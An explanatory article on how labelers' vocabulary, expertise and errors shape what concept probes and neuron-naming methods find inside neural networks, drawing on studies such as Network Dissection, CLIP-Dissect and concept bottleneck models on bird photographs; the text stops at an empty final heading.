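# How labelers' expertise and vocabulary limit the concepts that interpretability finds

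## What a concept probe measures and how its labels can fail

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers that each layer produces while the network processes an input. There can be thousands of them per layer, and none comes with a name. In one popular method of interpreting them, a labeler (an expert, a novice, a crowd worker, or sometimes a written rule or another model) marks which inputs contain a concept, a property such as "striped" or "the queen is under attack" that is either present or absent. A simple classifier called a probe then tests whether the activations contain information about the concept. Researchers can only probe for concepts that have been labeled, so the labeler's skill, jargon and blind spots may limit what they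 find.

### A probe for snakes

In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) built a simple probe for the concept "snake". They used an image network trained on a tenth of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, 17 of which are snakes. They labeled every photograph from those 17 classes "yes" and an equal number of random other photographs "no", which gave them 4,374 images for training the probe and 170 for testing it. They then ran the images through the frozen network up to a chosen layer, recorded the activations there, and fitted a linear classifier to predict the labels from those activations. The probe's accuracy on the test images was higher at deeper layers.

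In its usual form such a probe computes

p = σ(w·z + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here z is the list of activations for one input, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·z multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ converts w·z + b into a number p between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts w and b to make p high for the inputs labeled "yes" and low for the rest. Each input is a point in the space of activations, and the points where p = 0.5 form a flat boundary. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary and points from the "no" side to the "yes" side. It is called the concept vector, and usually only its direction matters.

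Probes need to be tested on held-out images because, with many activations and few training images, some boundary will nearly always separate any two groups. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 everyday objects, with 50 positive and 50 negative images each. All 148 probes classified their own training images perfectly, but their average accuracy on new images was 81%.

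Accuracy depends on where one puts the cut-off and on how common the concept is, so many researchers prefer the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1. The probe orders three of the four positive-negative pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used the AUC to score probes of a language model on 113 yes/no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball.

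A high AUC on held-out inputs shows that a linear classifier can extract information about the concept from the activations, but not that the network uses that information. Researchers train the probe separately, after the network has been trained, and Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) point out in their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that the probe may have learned only a correlation between the activations and the concept. For language models, this concern led researchers to develop control tasks, in which the same kind of probe has to learn arbitrary labels. Showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention, such as shifting the activations along the concept vector and checking whether the network's output changes.

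Researchers train a sparse autoencoder without labels and name its features afterwards, whereas a probe needs labels before training. The autoencoder is a second model that learns to reconstruct the first model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoders in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments had between about 16,000 and a million features. Often a language model names each feature by reading the texts where it is most active and writing a description, which can be wrong. One feature in their study picked out Italian examples with an AUC of 0.989, but its machine-written description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

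### What labelers leave out

Labelers can limit a probe through the categories available to them, their ability to recognize those categories, and their choice of what to mention. A missing category is the most complete of these failures and leaves the least evidence. If the label vocabulary lacks a concept, no one trains a probe for it, and no score drops. Methods that match neurons to concepts need a comprehensive set of labeled concepts, which Lee and colleagues call a strong assumption that is difficult to meet.

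The second concept that Konz and colleagues probed for is a transition from fine detail to smoothness, such as where pomegranate seeds lie against a flat background. Hardly anyone asked to list the contents of a photograph would write that down. Earlier researchers found the concept by studying individual neurons in a different image network, and put it into words afterwards. Konz and colleagues used the images that activated those neurons most strongly as positive examples, and their probes detected the concept best in the middle layers of their own network. This evidence is thin, because there were only 20 test images and the researchers themselves wondered whether the probe had simply learned to detect the edges of objects.

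A labeler may also know a category but not use it. An unmentioned instance is an input that has the concept but lacks the label for this reason. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) compared people's captions for a set of photographs with separate labels of the objects in them. Of the 73 kinds of object, the worst-affected appeared in captions about half as often as in the photographs. Many of the omitted objects were small. Others were too ordinary to mention, just as people call a Vespa yellow but don't say that bananas are.

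A classifier trained on such captions learns what people mention, omissions included. Misra and colleagues wrote the problem down as a sum:

P(mentioned) = P(mentioned if present) × P(present) + P(mentioned if absent) × P(absent),

with every probability depending on the image. They then trained a network to estimate the parts separately, although it only ever saw the captions. Average precision at predicting caption words rose from 34.0 to 36.3, a modest gain, but it does suggest that people's omissions follow a pattern regular enough for a model to learn. For a probe the consequence is a shifted concept. If the positives are bicycles in the foreground and the negatives include bicycles leaning on a distant wall, the concept vector points towards "bicycle worth mentioning".

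### The arithmetic of random mistakes

Labels can also simply be wrong. An error is random if it is unrelated to the input's other features, as when a labeler presses the wrong key, and systematic if it follows a pattern. The theory of random errors is exact and fairly reassuring.

Suppose a probe has a true AUC of 0.95, but it is tested on data where a fraction a = 0.1 of the positive labels and b = 0.2 of the negative labels are wrong. If we draw one example labeled positive and one labeled negative, there are four possible cases, because each label can be right or wrong.

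| What the pair really contains | Share of pairs | Chance that the labeled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| A true positive and a true negative, both labeled correctly | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Two true positives | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Two true negatives | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| A true negative and a true positive, with their labels swapped | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Multiplying across each row and adding up gives 0.815. With letters in place of numbers, the same sum simplifies to

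measured AUC = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b)/2.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved this formula in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. They assumed that the examples wrongly labeled positive are a random draw from all the true negatives, that those wrongly labeled negative are a random draw from all the true positives, and that a + b is below 1. A labeler who gets only the difficult cases wrong violates the assumption that errors are random.

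Even a perfect probe would score only 0.85 on these labels. So if a probe scores 0.95 against one person's labels and 0.815 against another's, the whole difference may come from the test labels. Anyone who knows a and b can invert the formula to recover the 0.95.

The values a and b are shares of the finished labels, not the rates at which a labeler makes mistakes, and for rare concepts the difference is large. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images contain a concept and labelers mention it for only 100 of them. All the labeled positives are correct, so a is 0. The 900 labeled negatives include 100 mistakes, so b is one ninth. A true AUC of 0.95 would then be measured as 0.90, a drop of just five points even though labelers did not mention half of the instances. This calculation holds only if the omissions are random, and Misra and colleagues found that they aren't.

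By this formula, measured AUC rises linearly with true AUC, so random label errors don't make the worse of two probes score higher, except by chance in a small test set. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, still cite this robustness as a reason to prefer AUC when labels are noisy.

Random label errors do less harm than one might fear in training as well as in testing. The simplest way to get a concept vector is to subtract the average activations of the negatives from the average activations of the positives. Under Menon and colleagues' assumption, each average becomes a blend of the two true averages, and the difference between the blends is (1 − a − b) times the true difference. The vector therefore gets shorter but keeps exactly the same direction. For a sigmoid probe, the direction is only approximately preserved, but Menon and colleagues showed that the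 chance of a "yes" label still rises strictly with the true chance that the concept is present, so the best possible ranking of the inputs stays the same.

All of this assumes plenty of data. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, trained ten-way probes on an image network's frozen activations for only 5,000 small photographs and tested them on correct labels. Accuracy was 82.6% with clean training labels. When they replaced 40% of the training labels with random wrong ones, the accuracy of a probe with default settings fell to 64.0%, because it used the less informative directions in the activations to fit the wrong labels. A probe with a well-chosen penalty on large weights reached 78.6% on the same noisy labels. However, Wang and Zhang chose the penalty using 1,000 correctly labeled images, which a researcher whose only labeler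 is unreliable would not have.

### Mistakes with a pattern

Human labelers rarely err at random. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to relabel two standard collections of tiny photographs. In the harder collection, which has 100 categories, about 40% of the labels were wrong, even though workers could consult an example image for every category. For images of a "pine tree", "shrew" or "streetcar", the most common label was wrong. Workers used "man" more than 750 times, though that category has 500 images, and "streetcar" only about 200 times. In the easier collection, mistakes also varied with what the image looked like, and a statistical test very strongly rejected the hypothesis that they depended only on the category.

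The pattern also made the mistakes more harmful. Wei and colleagues compared networks trained on the workers' labels with networks trained on artificial errors that had the same rates of confusion between categories. On the noisiest set of labels for the easier collection, the human errors lowered a standard network's accuracy by nine points more than the artificial ones did. Some answers counted as errors in the harder collection were accurate but reflected a different choice about what to mention. For example, many workers shown a man holding up a flatfish answered "man" where the official label was "flatfish".

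A systematic labeling error may not lower the probe's score. If a labeler can't tell shrews from mice and marks both as "shrew", the probe learns to detect small mouse-like animals. If the same labeler supplies the test labels, the probe's predictions match them almost perfectly, and the researcher reports that the network has a concept of shrews. The AUC formula can't correct for this error because the wrong positives are all mice, not a random sample of the negatives.

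A probe can detect a concept fairly well even when none of its positive training examples contain that concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse", ran it on images without horses, and collected 50 that it mistook for horse pictures. They then trained a second probe with those 50 images as its positives. On correctly labeled test images, the second probes detected the real concept with an average accuracy of 74% across all 148 concepts, against 81% for the normal probes. The two kinds of concept vector also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). By comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of only 0.44. Much of what the normal probes learned was evidently the setting, since their "car" probe responded to roads and vegetation.

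A probe can learn a spurious cue even when its labels are correct. Kantamneni and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature that separated AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to periods and other punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a period, and the human texts in a space. An ordinary probe trained on the same labels relied on the same difference.

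Coarse labels can cause a similar failure even when every label is correct. Suppose a labeler marks 100 leaves as "damaged", 80 with holes chewed by insects and 20 with spots caused by a fungus. A probe that detects only holes finds 80% of the positives. If it gives the 20 spotted leaves the same low score as the healthy ones, its AUC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, which most people would report as a success without noticing the fungus. A better probe might detect both kinds of damage and have an AUC close to 1, but its concept vector would mix the two, so the fungus still wouldn't have its own direction. Training a separate probe for each kind of damage requires a labeler who knows the difference and has a word for each.

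### Same network, same inputs, different labelers

Researchers can measure how much the labeler matters by changing only the labeler. They can have a novice and an expert label the same photographs, train one probe on each set of labels from the same frozen activations, and score both probes against both people's labels on held-out photographs. If the novice's mistakes are random, the novice's probe will do nearly as well as the expert's against the expert's labels, and both will score lower against the novice's labels. If the novice has a different property in mind, as with the shrews, the novice's probe will do well on the novice's labels and clearly worse on the expert's. The angle between the two concept vectors gives a second check. Concepts that only the expert has a word for need a separate count, because there is no novice's probe to compare. The expert can also be wrong, and this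 test can't find concepts that neither person has a word for.

Wei and colleagues' easier collection comes close to what is needed to test the effect of labelers' expertise, since three workers labeled each of its 50,000 training images. But the workers were anonymous and nobody sorted them by skill. The study also trained its networks on the labels, so changing the labels changed the network too. Few studies hold the network and the inputs fixed while varying how much the labelers know, so for most domains researchers have to infer the effect of expertise from comparisons in which something else also changed.

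## Image classifiers explained with lists of everyday words

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced an automatic way to name the individual units of an image network. A unit here is a small detector that the network applies at every position in a photograph, so its activations form a coarse map of where it responds and how strongly. Bau and colleagues treated each unit as if it already detected something and searched a long list of words for the best fit, without training probes.

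Bau and colleagues took their list from Broden, a collection they assembled from five existing sets of labeled images. People had outlined the objects, parts and materials in these images. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, and software assigned the colors. After merging synonyms and dropping labels with fewer than ten images, the researchers had 1,197 concepts. Most are scenes, objects and parts of objects, with only 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colors.

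The procedure for one unit has four steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's map of activations.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed, counting every position in every image. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and keep the area above the threshold.
3. For each concept, measure the area that lies both in the kept area and in the regions with that label. Divide it by the area that lies in at least one of the two.
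4. Name the unit after the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit's kept areas add up to 1,000 pixels, people outlined 3,000 pixels of dogs, and 400 pixels belong to both. The score for "dog" is then 400 / (1,000 + 3,000 − 400), or 0.11. The kept area is so small that even a unit that responds to only one concept can score barely above the cut-off of 0.04. If sky filled a tenth of the total image area, for example, a unit that responded only to sky would score 0.05.

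The method can only give a unit a name that is in Broden. As Bau and colleagues acknowledged, a unit that detects something understandable but unlisted will score badly. It then gets no name, or the name of something that overlaps with it. For units that people had been able to describe, Bau and colleagues asked crowd workers whether the automatic names and the human-written ones fitted the image patches that activated each unit most. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer they accepted 37% and 82%, and Bau and colleagues blamed the shortage of colors and textures in Broden. People had called one unit "horizontal lines", but the method named it "crosswalk".

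The final layer of a classifier allows a more objective check, because each unit there stands for one class and its correct name is the name of that class. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) ran this check on a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Broden had no exact match for 98 of the classes, so Network Dissection could not have named those units correctly. It named only 44% of the other 267 correctly, even though Broden contained the right word for each.

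### One network, two sets of photographs

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier twice, using two parts of the Broden dataset, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). They compared the 123 units that received a name with both. For 69 of these, the two names meant very different things (the main text says 60, but the appendix lists 69). One unit was named a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal. Another changed from "tent" to "bus". They didn't count milder disagreements, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

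Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether these units respond to two things, which would make both names right, and found that only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both concepts. The check isn't quite conclusive, because a unit that responds to both horses and pool tables would score badly for "horse" in a dataset with few horses. Either way, a researcher with only one of the datasets would have reported one name and had no reason to suspect the other.

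The two datasets differ in their photographs as well as their words. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to be close-ups of a person or animal on a bed. The unit names therefore don't show how much the word list alone matters.

In a second comparison, Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the words the same. They took 32 concepts that both datasets label and trained a probe for each concept on each dataset. The probes worked well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two vectors for the same word had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, and for "bag" it was 0.006. Two random directions in a layer of this size (512 units) would typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so most of these pairs were close to unrelated. Some of the difference may be noise from fitting the probes. Also,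 because activations are correlated, two probes can point in different directions and still classify most photographs the same way. Even so, I would not call either vector for "bag" the network's concept of a bag.

The same instability appears when researchers explain whole classes by the concepts that best predict them. The concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when they used ADE20k, but plaything and road when they used Pascal.

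Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts are harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. The median average precision, adjusted to make rare and common categories comparable, was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. One method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. Bathroom scored 43.3%, and all five concepts scored lower, the lowest at 9.6%. If the network recognizes bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs, it probably doesn't recognize bathrooms by first finding the bathtub. However, the comparison favors the scene classes, because the network was trained on them directly, while only a linear probe was trained for each concept, sometimes on little more than ten positive images.

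Long lists are also hard for people to use. In a study with 125 crowd workers, most had to mark which concepts from a list were in a photograph. They recognized 72% of the concepts present when the list had 8 and only 57% when it had 32, although the median time per photograph rose from 17 to 46 seconds. Marking the concepts helped them little in guessing which of four classes the network had chosen. They guessed correctly 63% to 65% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had seen only example photographs. Most participants preferred explanations with 8 to 32 concepts, and Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying below 32. The missed concepts are a bigger problem for labeling, because people overlooked more than a quarter of these ordinary things even when they had to answer yes or no for each one.

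### People who supply the words

Without a list, people have to invent the names. *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018) studied how well five annotators agreed when they named the features of a bird species classifier. The researchers condensed the network's evidence for each of 12 species into five features, with almost no loss of accuracy, and made about 1,500 heat maps showing which part of a photograph had activated a feature. The annotators sorted the maps into groups and named the groups as they liked.

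The annotators left 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed for most species. They largely agreed on which ones, since the most common outcomes were that all five annotators named a map or none did. Some unnamed maps looked like noise, while others made sense but were too rare to form a group. The annotators' groups were also fairly similar. When the researchers paired each group of one annotator with at most one group of another, the pairs covered 78% of the maps that both had named. This rose to 91% when one annotator's group could match several of the other's.

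The names matched less well. Paired groups had equivalent names for only 57% of the maps, even with "beak" and "nose" counting as equivalent. Under a lenient standard, where one name only had to include the other, as "wing and eye" includes "wing", the figure was 98%. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues didn't compare novices with birdwatchers, so their study measures how much names vary between people, but not the effect of expertise.

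Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2025), in *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, tested whether machine-learning engineers could recognize the concepts that influence a classifier. They adjusted an image generator step by step so that its pictures represented concepts with more influence. They measured influence as the share of zebra photographs for which a small shift along the concept vector raises the network's score for "zebra". The search produced three sets of pictures, which had started from the words "stripes", "running" and "mud", in descending order of influence. They showed the sets to 19 engineers and asked which were relevant, without revealing that all three were. Every engineer chose "stripes" and some chose "mud", but most missed "running".

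The pictures for "running" show trees like those in the background of the zebra photographs. The engineers could see this in the pictures without needing a word for it. Presumably they expected the network to rely on the animal. An engineer who expected that wouldn't collect pictures of trees to train a probe, so the concept would be left out before any labeling began.

In a separate survey, 50 people saw a photograph with two sets of pictures and could choose either, both or neither as a reason for the network's answer. Laypeople did not choose the generated pictures 92% of the time, compared with 65% for computer science graduates who knew some AI. Both groups nearly always accepted patches cut from photographs of the class itself. This is direct evidence that people's background affects which concepts they consider, though the relevant expertise was in AI, not animals. It also assumes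 that the generated concepts matter to the network, which was measured by a score that the researchers had tuned the generator to raise. Their method still relies on word lists, since each search starts from 20 words that another model supplies when asked about patterns, colors, textures and backgrounds.

### Longer lists and image-text models

An obvious response to these limits is to use more words. Oikarinen and Weng made this easy with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions to measure how well a text fits an image. CLIP scores every photograph against every word on a list, and each unit gets the word whose scores best match its activations, so nobody has to outline anything in the photographs. The method found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed units even when using a collection with no pictures of dogs.

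Oikarinen and Weng also varied the list but kept the network, photographs and matching method the same. They scored how closely the names for 1,000 output units matched the correct class names in meaning, where 1 means identical.

| Word list | Average similarity to the correct name |
|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| 3,000 common English words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common English words | 0.47 |
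| 20,000 common English words | 0.53 |
| The 1,000 class names | 0.97 |

Longer word lists helped, but a list of the thousand class names helped far more than one of twenty thousand common words. With the class names, 95% of the output units got exactly the right name. This only works for output units, because nobody has a list of correct names for units in the middle of a network.

More recent studies confirm that longer or open-ended lists reveal concepts that shorter ones miss. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) used CLIP and 30,427 words to name units in a network trained on video from an infant's point of view and transcripts of the parents' speech. Some units matched concepts that were not in the network's own training vocabulary. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed list with a language model that proposed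 and revised names. On average, 25% of the concepts it found were ones that predefined vocabularies had missed. Its names also predicted the units' activity better, raising AUC by up to 0.15 on ImageNet and up to 0.05 on photographs of scenes.

Many current methods still use a fixed list, and the source of that list matters. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), a language model writes exactly 25 short phrases for each class. The list in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) began as the 13,000 or so most frequent words in a set of photo captions, which the researchers cut to 1,500. Captions are a doubtful source because, as Misra and colleagues found, people leave a lot out of them. The paper that used them does include a useful test for missing concepts, which erases every listed concept from the network's activations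 and counts how often the network's answer stays the same. If that happens too often, the list is too small, although the test doesn't show which words to add.

An image-text model can also misapply the words it has. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared such models' labels with expert annotations. On bird attributes, the best model found over 90% of the instances, and over 90% of its labels were correct. On computer-generated images of simple shapes, the best model was CLIP, and both figures were barely above 30%. Oikarinen and Weng themselves warned that CLIP might fail on specialist material such as astronomical images. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) replaced CLIP with a model trained on mammograms, but still chose each unit's name from a predefined set.

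La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replaced the human labelers with a segmentation model that outlined the regions, and kept the same scene classifier, ADE20k photographs and word list. The overlap scores were about as good as with human outlines, but for the units' strongest activations, the two sets of explanations shared only 56% of their concepts. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player". In other cases, the list had no word for the pattern that the unit detected. One unit seemed to respond to shop windows, which ADE20k doesn't label, and both methods produced words like "trade name" and "brand". When the researchers added the missing words, the explanation changed and its overlap score rose.

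Recognizing a shop in a picture is easy, but La Rosa and Gilpin also examined a network trained to tell bird species apart, where the right words are less familiar. When the concepts came from ADE20k's photographs and human labels, the explanations included "pool table", with an overlap score of 0.33, so even an absurd name can score high. When they came from a list of bird species, colors and body parts, 100 participants rated their relevance at 4.30 out of 5, against 1.51 for ADE20k's. A third method, limited to a standard list of everyday objects, often produced just "bird" or "animal". Participants rated the relevance of its concepts at only 2.59, but rated them as the best match to the highlighted regions. La Rosa and Gilpin suspect that people without expertise find it hard to give "bird" a low rating, even though it applies to every photograph in the collection and so doesn't help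 tell species apart.

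## Bird features labeled by crowds and by birdwatchers

Label errors are easier to study in birds than in most subjects, because nearly every clear photograph has a correct species name and many amateurs know it. The standard collection is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, with 11,788 photographs of 200 species. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) lists 312 yes/no attributes in 28 groups, taken from an online tool for identifying birds. Most describe the color, pattern or shape of a body part, such as belly color, which has 15 options.

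Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, applied these words to the photographs. CUB uses a birdwatcher's vocabulary, but most of the workers weren't birdwatchers, so they might not recognize every category on the list. A single worker supplied each label, along with a certainty rating from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). Wah and colleagues warned that attribute labels are more subjective and error-prone than the names of objects. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) noted that some workers might call a species' belly red while others call it rufous, or reddish brown.

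### What a majority vote repairs and erases

Koh and colleagues used CUB to test concept bottleneck models, which depend on human labels. Such a model first predicts the labeled concepts from a photograph, then predicts the species from those concepts alone. A user who sees that the model has mistaken a black wing for a brown one can correct that concept's score and have the model predict the species again. The most accurate version identified 80% of the test birds, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network.

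Because the workers' labels were inconsistent, Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow photograph gets it. The researchers then dropped every attribute that fewer than 10 species had after the vote. This left 112 of the 312 attributes, so the other 200 became missing categories even though workers had labeled them.

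A majority vote removes almost all random errors. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, and if workers independently got 20% of the labels wrong, the majority would be wrong less than once in 4,000 votes. Systematic errors can remain after the vote or even get worse. If 45% of the workers call a belly red, 45% call it rufous and the rest choose something else, neither color has a majority, so the species ends up with no belly color.

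The vote also erases differences between birds within a species. If 70% of the photographs of a species show red males and the others show brown females, the females are labeled red too. Young birds are labeled with adult plumage, and a bird photographed from behind is given a belly color that the photograph doesn't show. Koh and colleagues acknowledged such exceptions but thought the approximation was mostly true. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, also used the vote because the original labels were too noisy, but warned that it could make models less fair in some cases.

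In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the species-level labels produced by the vote agree with the workers' original labels in about 82% of cases. Agreement is only 84% among labels with the highest certainty rating, so the workers' doubts explain little of the mismatch. Some of the remaining disagreements are workers' mistakes, such as describing the tail in a photograph that shows only the head. In others, the worker was right about that particular bird and the vote was wrong.

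After the vote, a model can achieve perfect concept accuracy by recognizing the species and predicting its 112 concept labels, without using the belly or wings in the image. A model that reproduced the workers' original labels exactly would score only 82% on the species-level labels. The two standard models that Saralajew and colleagues trained scored about 95%, which suggests that they were partly predicting what is typical of the species.

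Saralajew and colleagues also gave classifiers only the workers' labels for the 112 concepts in each photograph, and the best classifier identified the right species 37.5% of the time. Bottleneck models often exceed 70%, so their concept scores must contain information that the workers' labels don't. Some of that information may be legitimate, since a network can detect a shade of brown that a yes/no label can't record.

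A model can score a concept using the wrong part of the bird. Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each concept score from a single small patch of the photograph, so the location of the evidence is known exactly. They trained it once on the species-level labels and once on the workers' own labels, with the same photographs and the same 112 concepts. With species-level labels, the strongest evidence for body concepts was near the correct body part in only 18% of cases, and the model mostly used the head instead. With the workers' labels, the figure rose to 46%. When all photographs of a species have identical labels, the head predicts the wing and tail labels as well as the wing and tail do, because the head is very distinctive of the species.

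This is direct evidence that changing only the labels can change what a concept detector responds to. Both sets of labels came from the same workers, so the result doesn't compare levels of skill. Even with the workers' labels, the evidence was in the right place for only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts.

### Crowd workers, birdwatchers and ecologists

In *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015) gave the same quizzes to Mechanical Turk workers and to experienced birdwatchers recruited through the Facebook page of eBird, a website where people record bird sightings. Each quiz had 10 photographs. Participants chose the species from 37 options for sparrows or 32 for shorebirds, and could browse example pictures of every option.

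The birdwatchers made two to four times fewer errors and took about 8 seconds per photograph, while the workers took 19. A majority vote of ten workers still had an error rate above 30% with 37 options, worse than a single birdwatcher. If the workers' mistakes had been independent and spread over the 36 wrong species, the vote should have canceled most of them out. Evidently many workers mixed up the same species, so adding more workers didn't help.

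Van Horn and colleagues also asked workers and volunteers to click on 11 body parts, such as the beak and the tail. This task didn't require expertise, and the two groups did equally well. Labeling CUB's attributes probably requires a level of expertise between those of the two tasks. Anyone can see that a wing has stripes, but choosing between "red" and "rufous" takes some practice with the words. Neither experiment tested attributes, so the effect of expertise on them is an inference.

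Experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology then checked the species names in CUB and found that 494 were wrong, a little over 4%. That is far below the error rate in the quizzes because CUB's workers didn't have to name the birds. Wah and colleagues had searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each species, and the workers only removed pictures that looked wrong. Much of the expertise therefore came from the photographers. The workers also removed 11.6% of the correct pictures, on average, and tended to remove the hardest ones.

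ImageNet's creators used a similar process, with Google's image search and members of the public. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had 20 specialists, all with at least a graduate-level education in their field, recheck the labels on its wild animal photographs. The specialists judged 13,450 test photographs from 269 classes, usually with two or three people per photograph. They found 12.3% of the labels wrong, even though ties counted in favor of the existing label. The error rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles.

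The mistakes had recognizable causes:

- Of the 50 photographs labeled "black-footed ferret", an endangered species, 48 were wrong, and almost all of those showed pet ferrets.
- In the class "kit fox", which is a species, 92% of the photographs showed young foxes of other species, because "kit" is also a word for a young fox.
- About half of the "leaf beetles" were not leaf beetles, and most of these were other beetles sitting on leaves.
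- Herons and egrets made up 22% of the "cranes".

As with the shrews and mice, a probe trained on photographs like these would learn "ferret", "young fox" or "beetle on a leaf" and still score well. Wrong labels matter more when the concept is narrow. In ImageNet's "night snake" class, 82% of the labels were wrong. A probe for night snakes would be nearly worthless, but the errors would do little harm to the broad "snake" probe that Konz and colleagues trained if most of the mislabeled animals are other kinds of snake.

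The specialists also objected to the categories themselves. They judged 11.5% of the classes unclear and found that 11.9% overlapped with another class. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for meerkats and mongooses, although a meerkat is a kind of mongoose. One specialist explained that whether a katydid counts as a cricket depends on how broadly one defines "cricket", and that people in Britain call katydids "bush-crickets". More knowledge doesn't settle such a question, so even perfect expert labels depend partly on a choice of definition.

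### Why experts use other words

All these studies gave labelers a name to choose or check. People also use different words when they describe animals freely. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, measured this difference in people who knew either birds or dogs well. Most had more than 20 years of experience, and none was an expert in both. Each person could therefore serve as an expert on one animal and a novice on the other, which rules out the possibility that experts are simply more talkative.

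In the first experiment, 12 bird experts and 12 dog experts had two minutes per word to list the characteristics of an animal, a bird, a dog and several particular kinds such as a robin or a beagle. Tanaka and Taylor counted a feature as new if the person had not already listed it for a broader category, so "has wings" is new for "bird" but not for "robin". Novices added many features for "bird" and far fewer for "robin". Experts added almost as many for the particular kinds as for the general one.

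The bird experts' extra features were mostly about behavior, such as where a bird lives and how it feeds. Experts listed an average of 5.1 new behavioral features for each kind of bird, compared with 3.2 for novices. They named about as many body parts as novices did but qualified them about twice as often (1.25 times against 0.58), as in "curved beak" instead of "beak". The two groups hardly differed on color and size (1.5 against 1.4). CUB's list contains only visual attributes, so it covers the kinds of feature where novices are closest to experts and leaves out behavior, where the gap was widest.

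In the second experiment, bird experts and dog experts had to name pictures as fast as possible. The bird experts used a specific name such as "robin" or "cardinal" for 74% of the birds. The dog experts did so for only 40% of the dogs, possibly because their hobby is more about handling and breeding than about telling breeds apart. Outside their field, the experts gave a specific name 21% of the time and otherwise said "bird" or "dog".

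Those novices nearly always knew the specific name. Tanaka and Taylor asked for it afterwards and had to exclude only 3% of the trials because someone couldn't supply it. The birds were common ones, and ignorance would surely matter more for rarer species. But if a researcher had used the quick answers as labels, most of the robins shown to novices would not have been labeled "robin". Asking "Is this a robin?" would have avoided the problem.

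In a third experiment, experts confirmed that a picture showed a robin as quickly as they confirmed that it showed a bird. Tanaka and Philibert (2022), in *The Expertise of Perception*, call this a downward shift, in which experts recognize things at a more specific level than novices do.

Experts also make categories finer when they can change them. Van Horn and colleagues let the Cornell experts organize a new collection of 48,562 photographs of North American birds, and the experts split species by sex, age and plumage wherever these made a visible difference. For example, they split two species of hawk into six categories. The majority vote on CUB erases these distinctions, and the researchers thought they would have been hard to capture without someone who knew birds.

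### Random noise in concept labels

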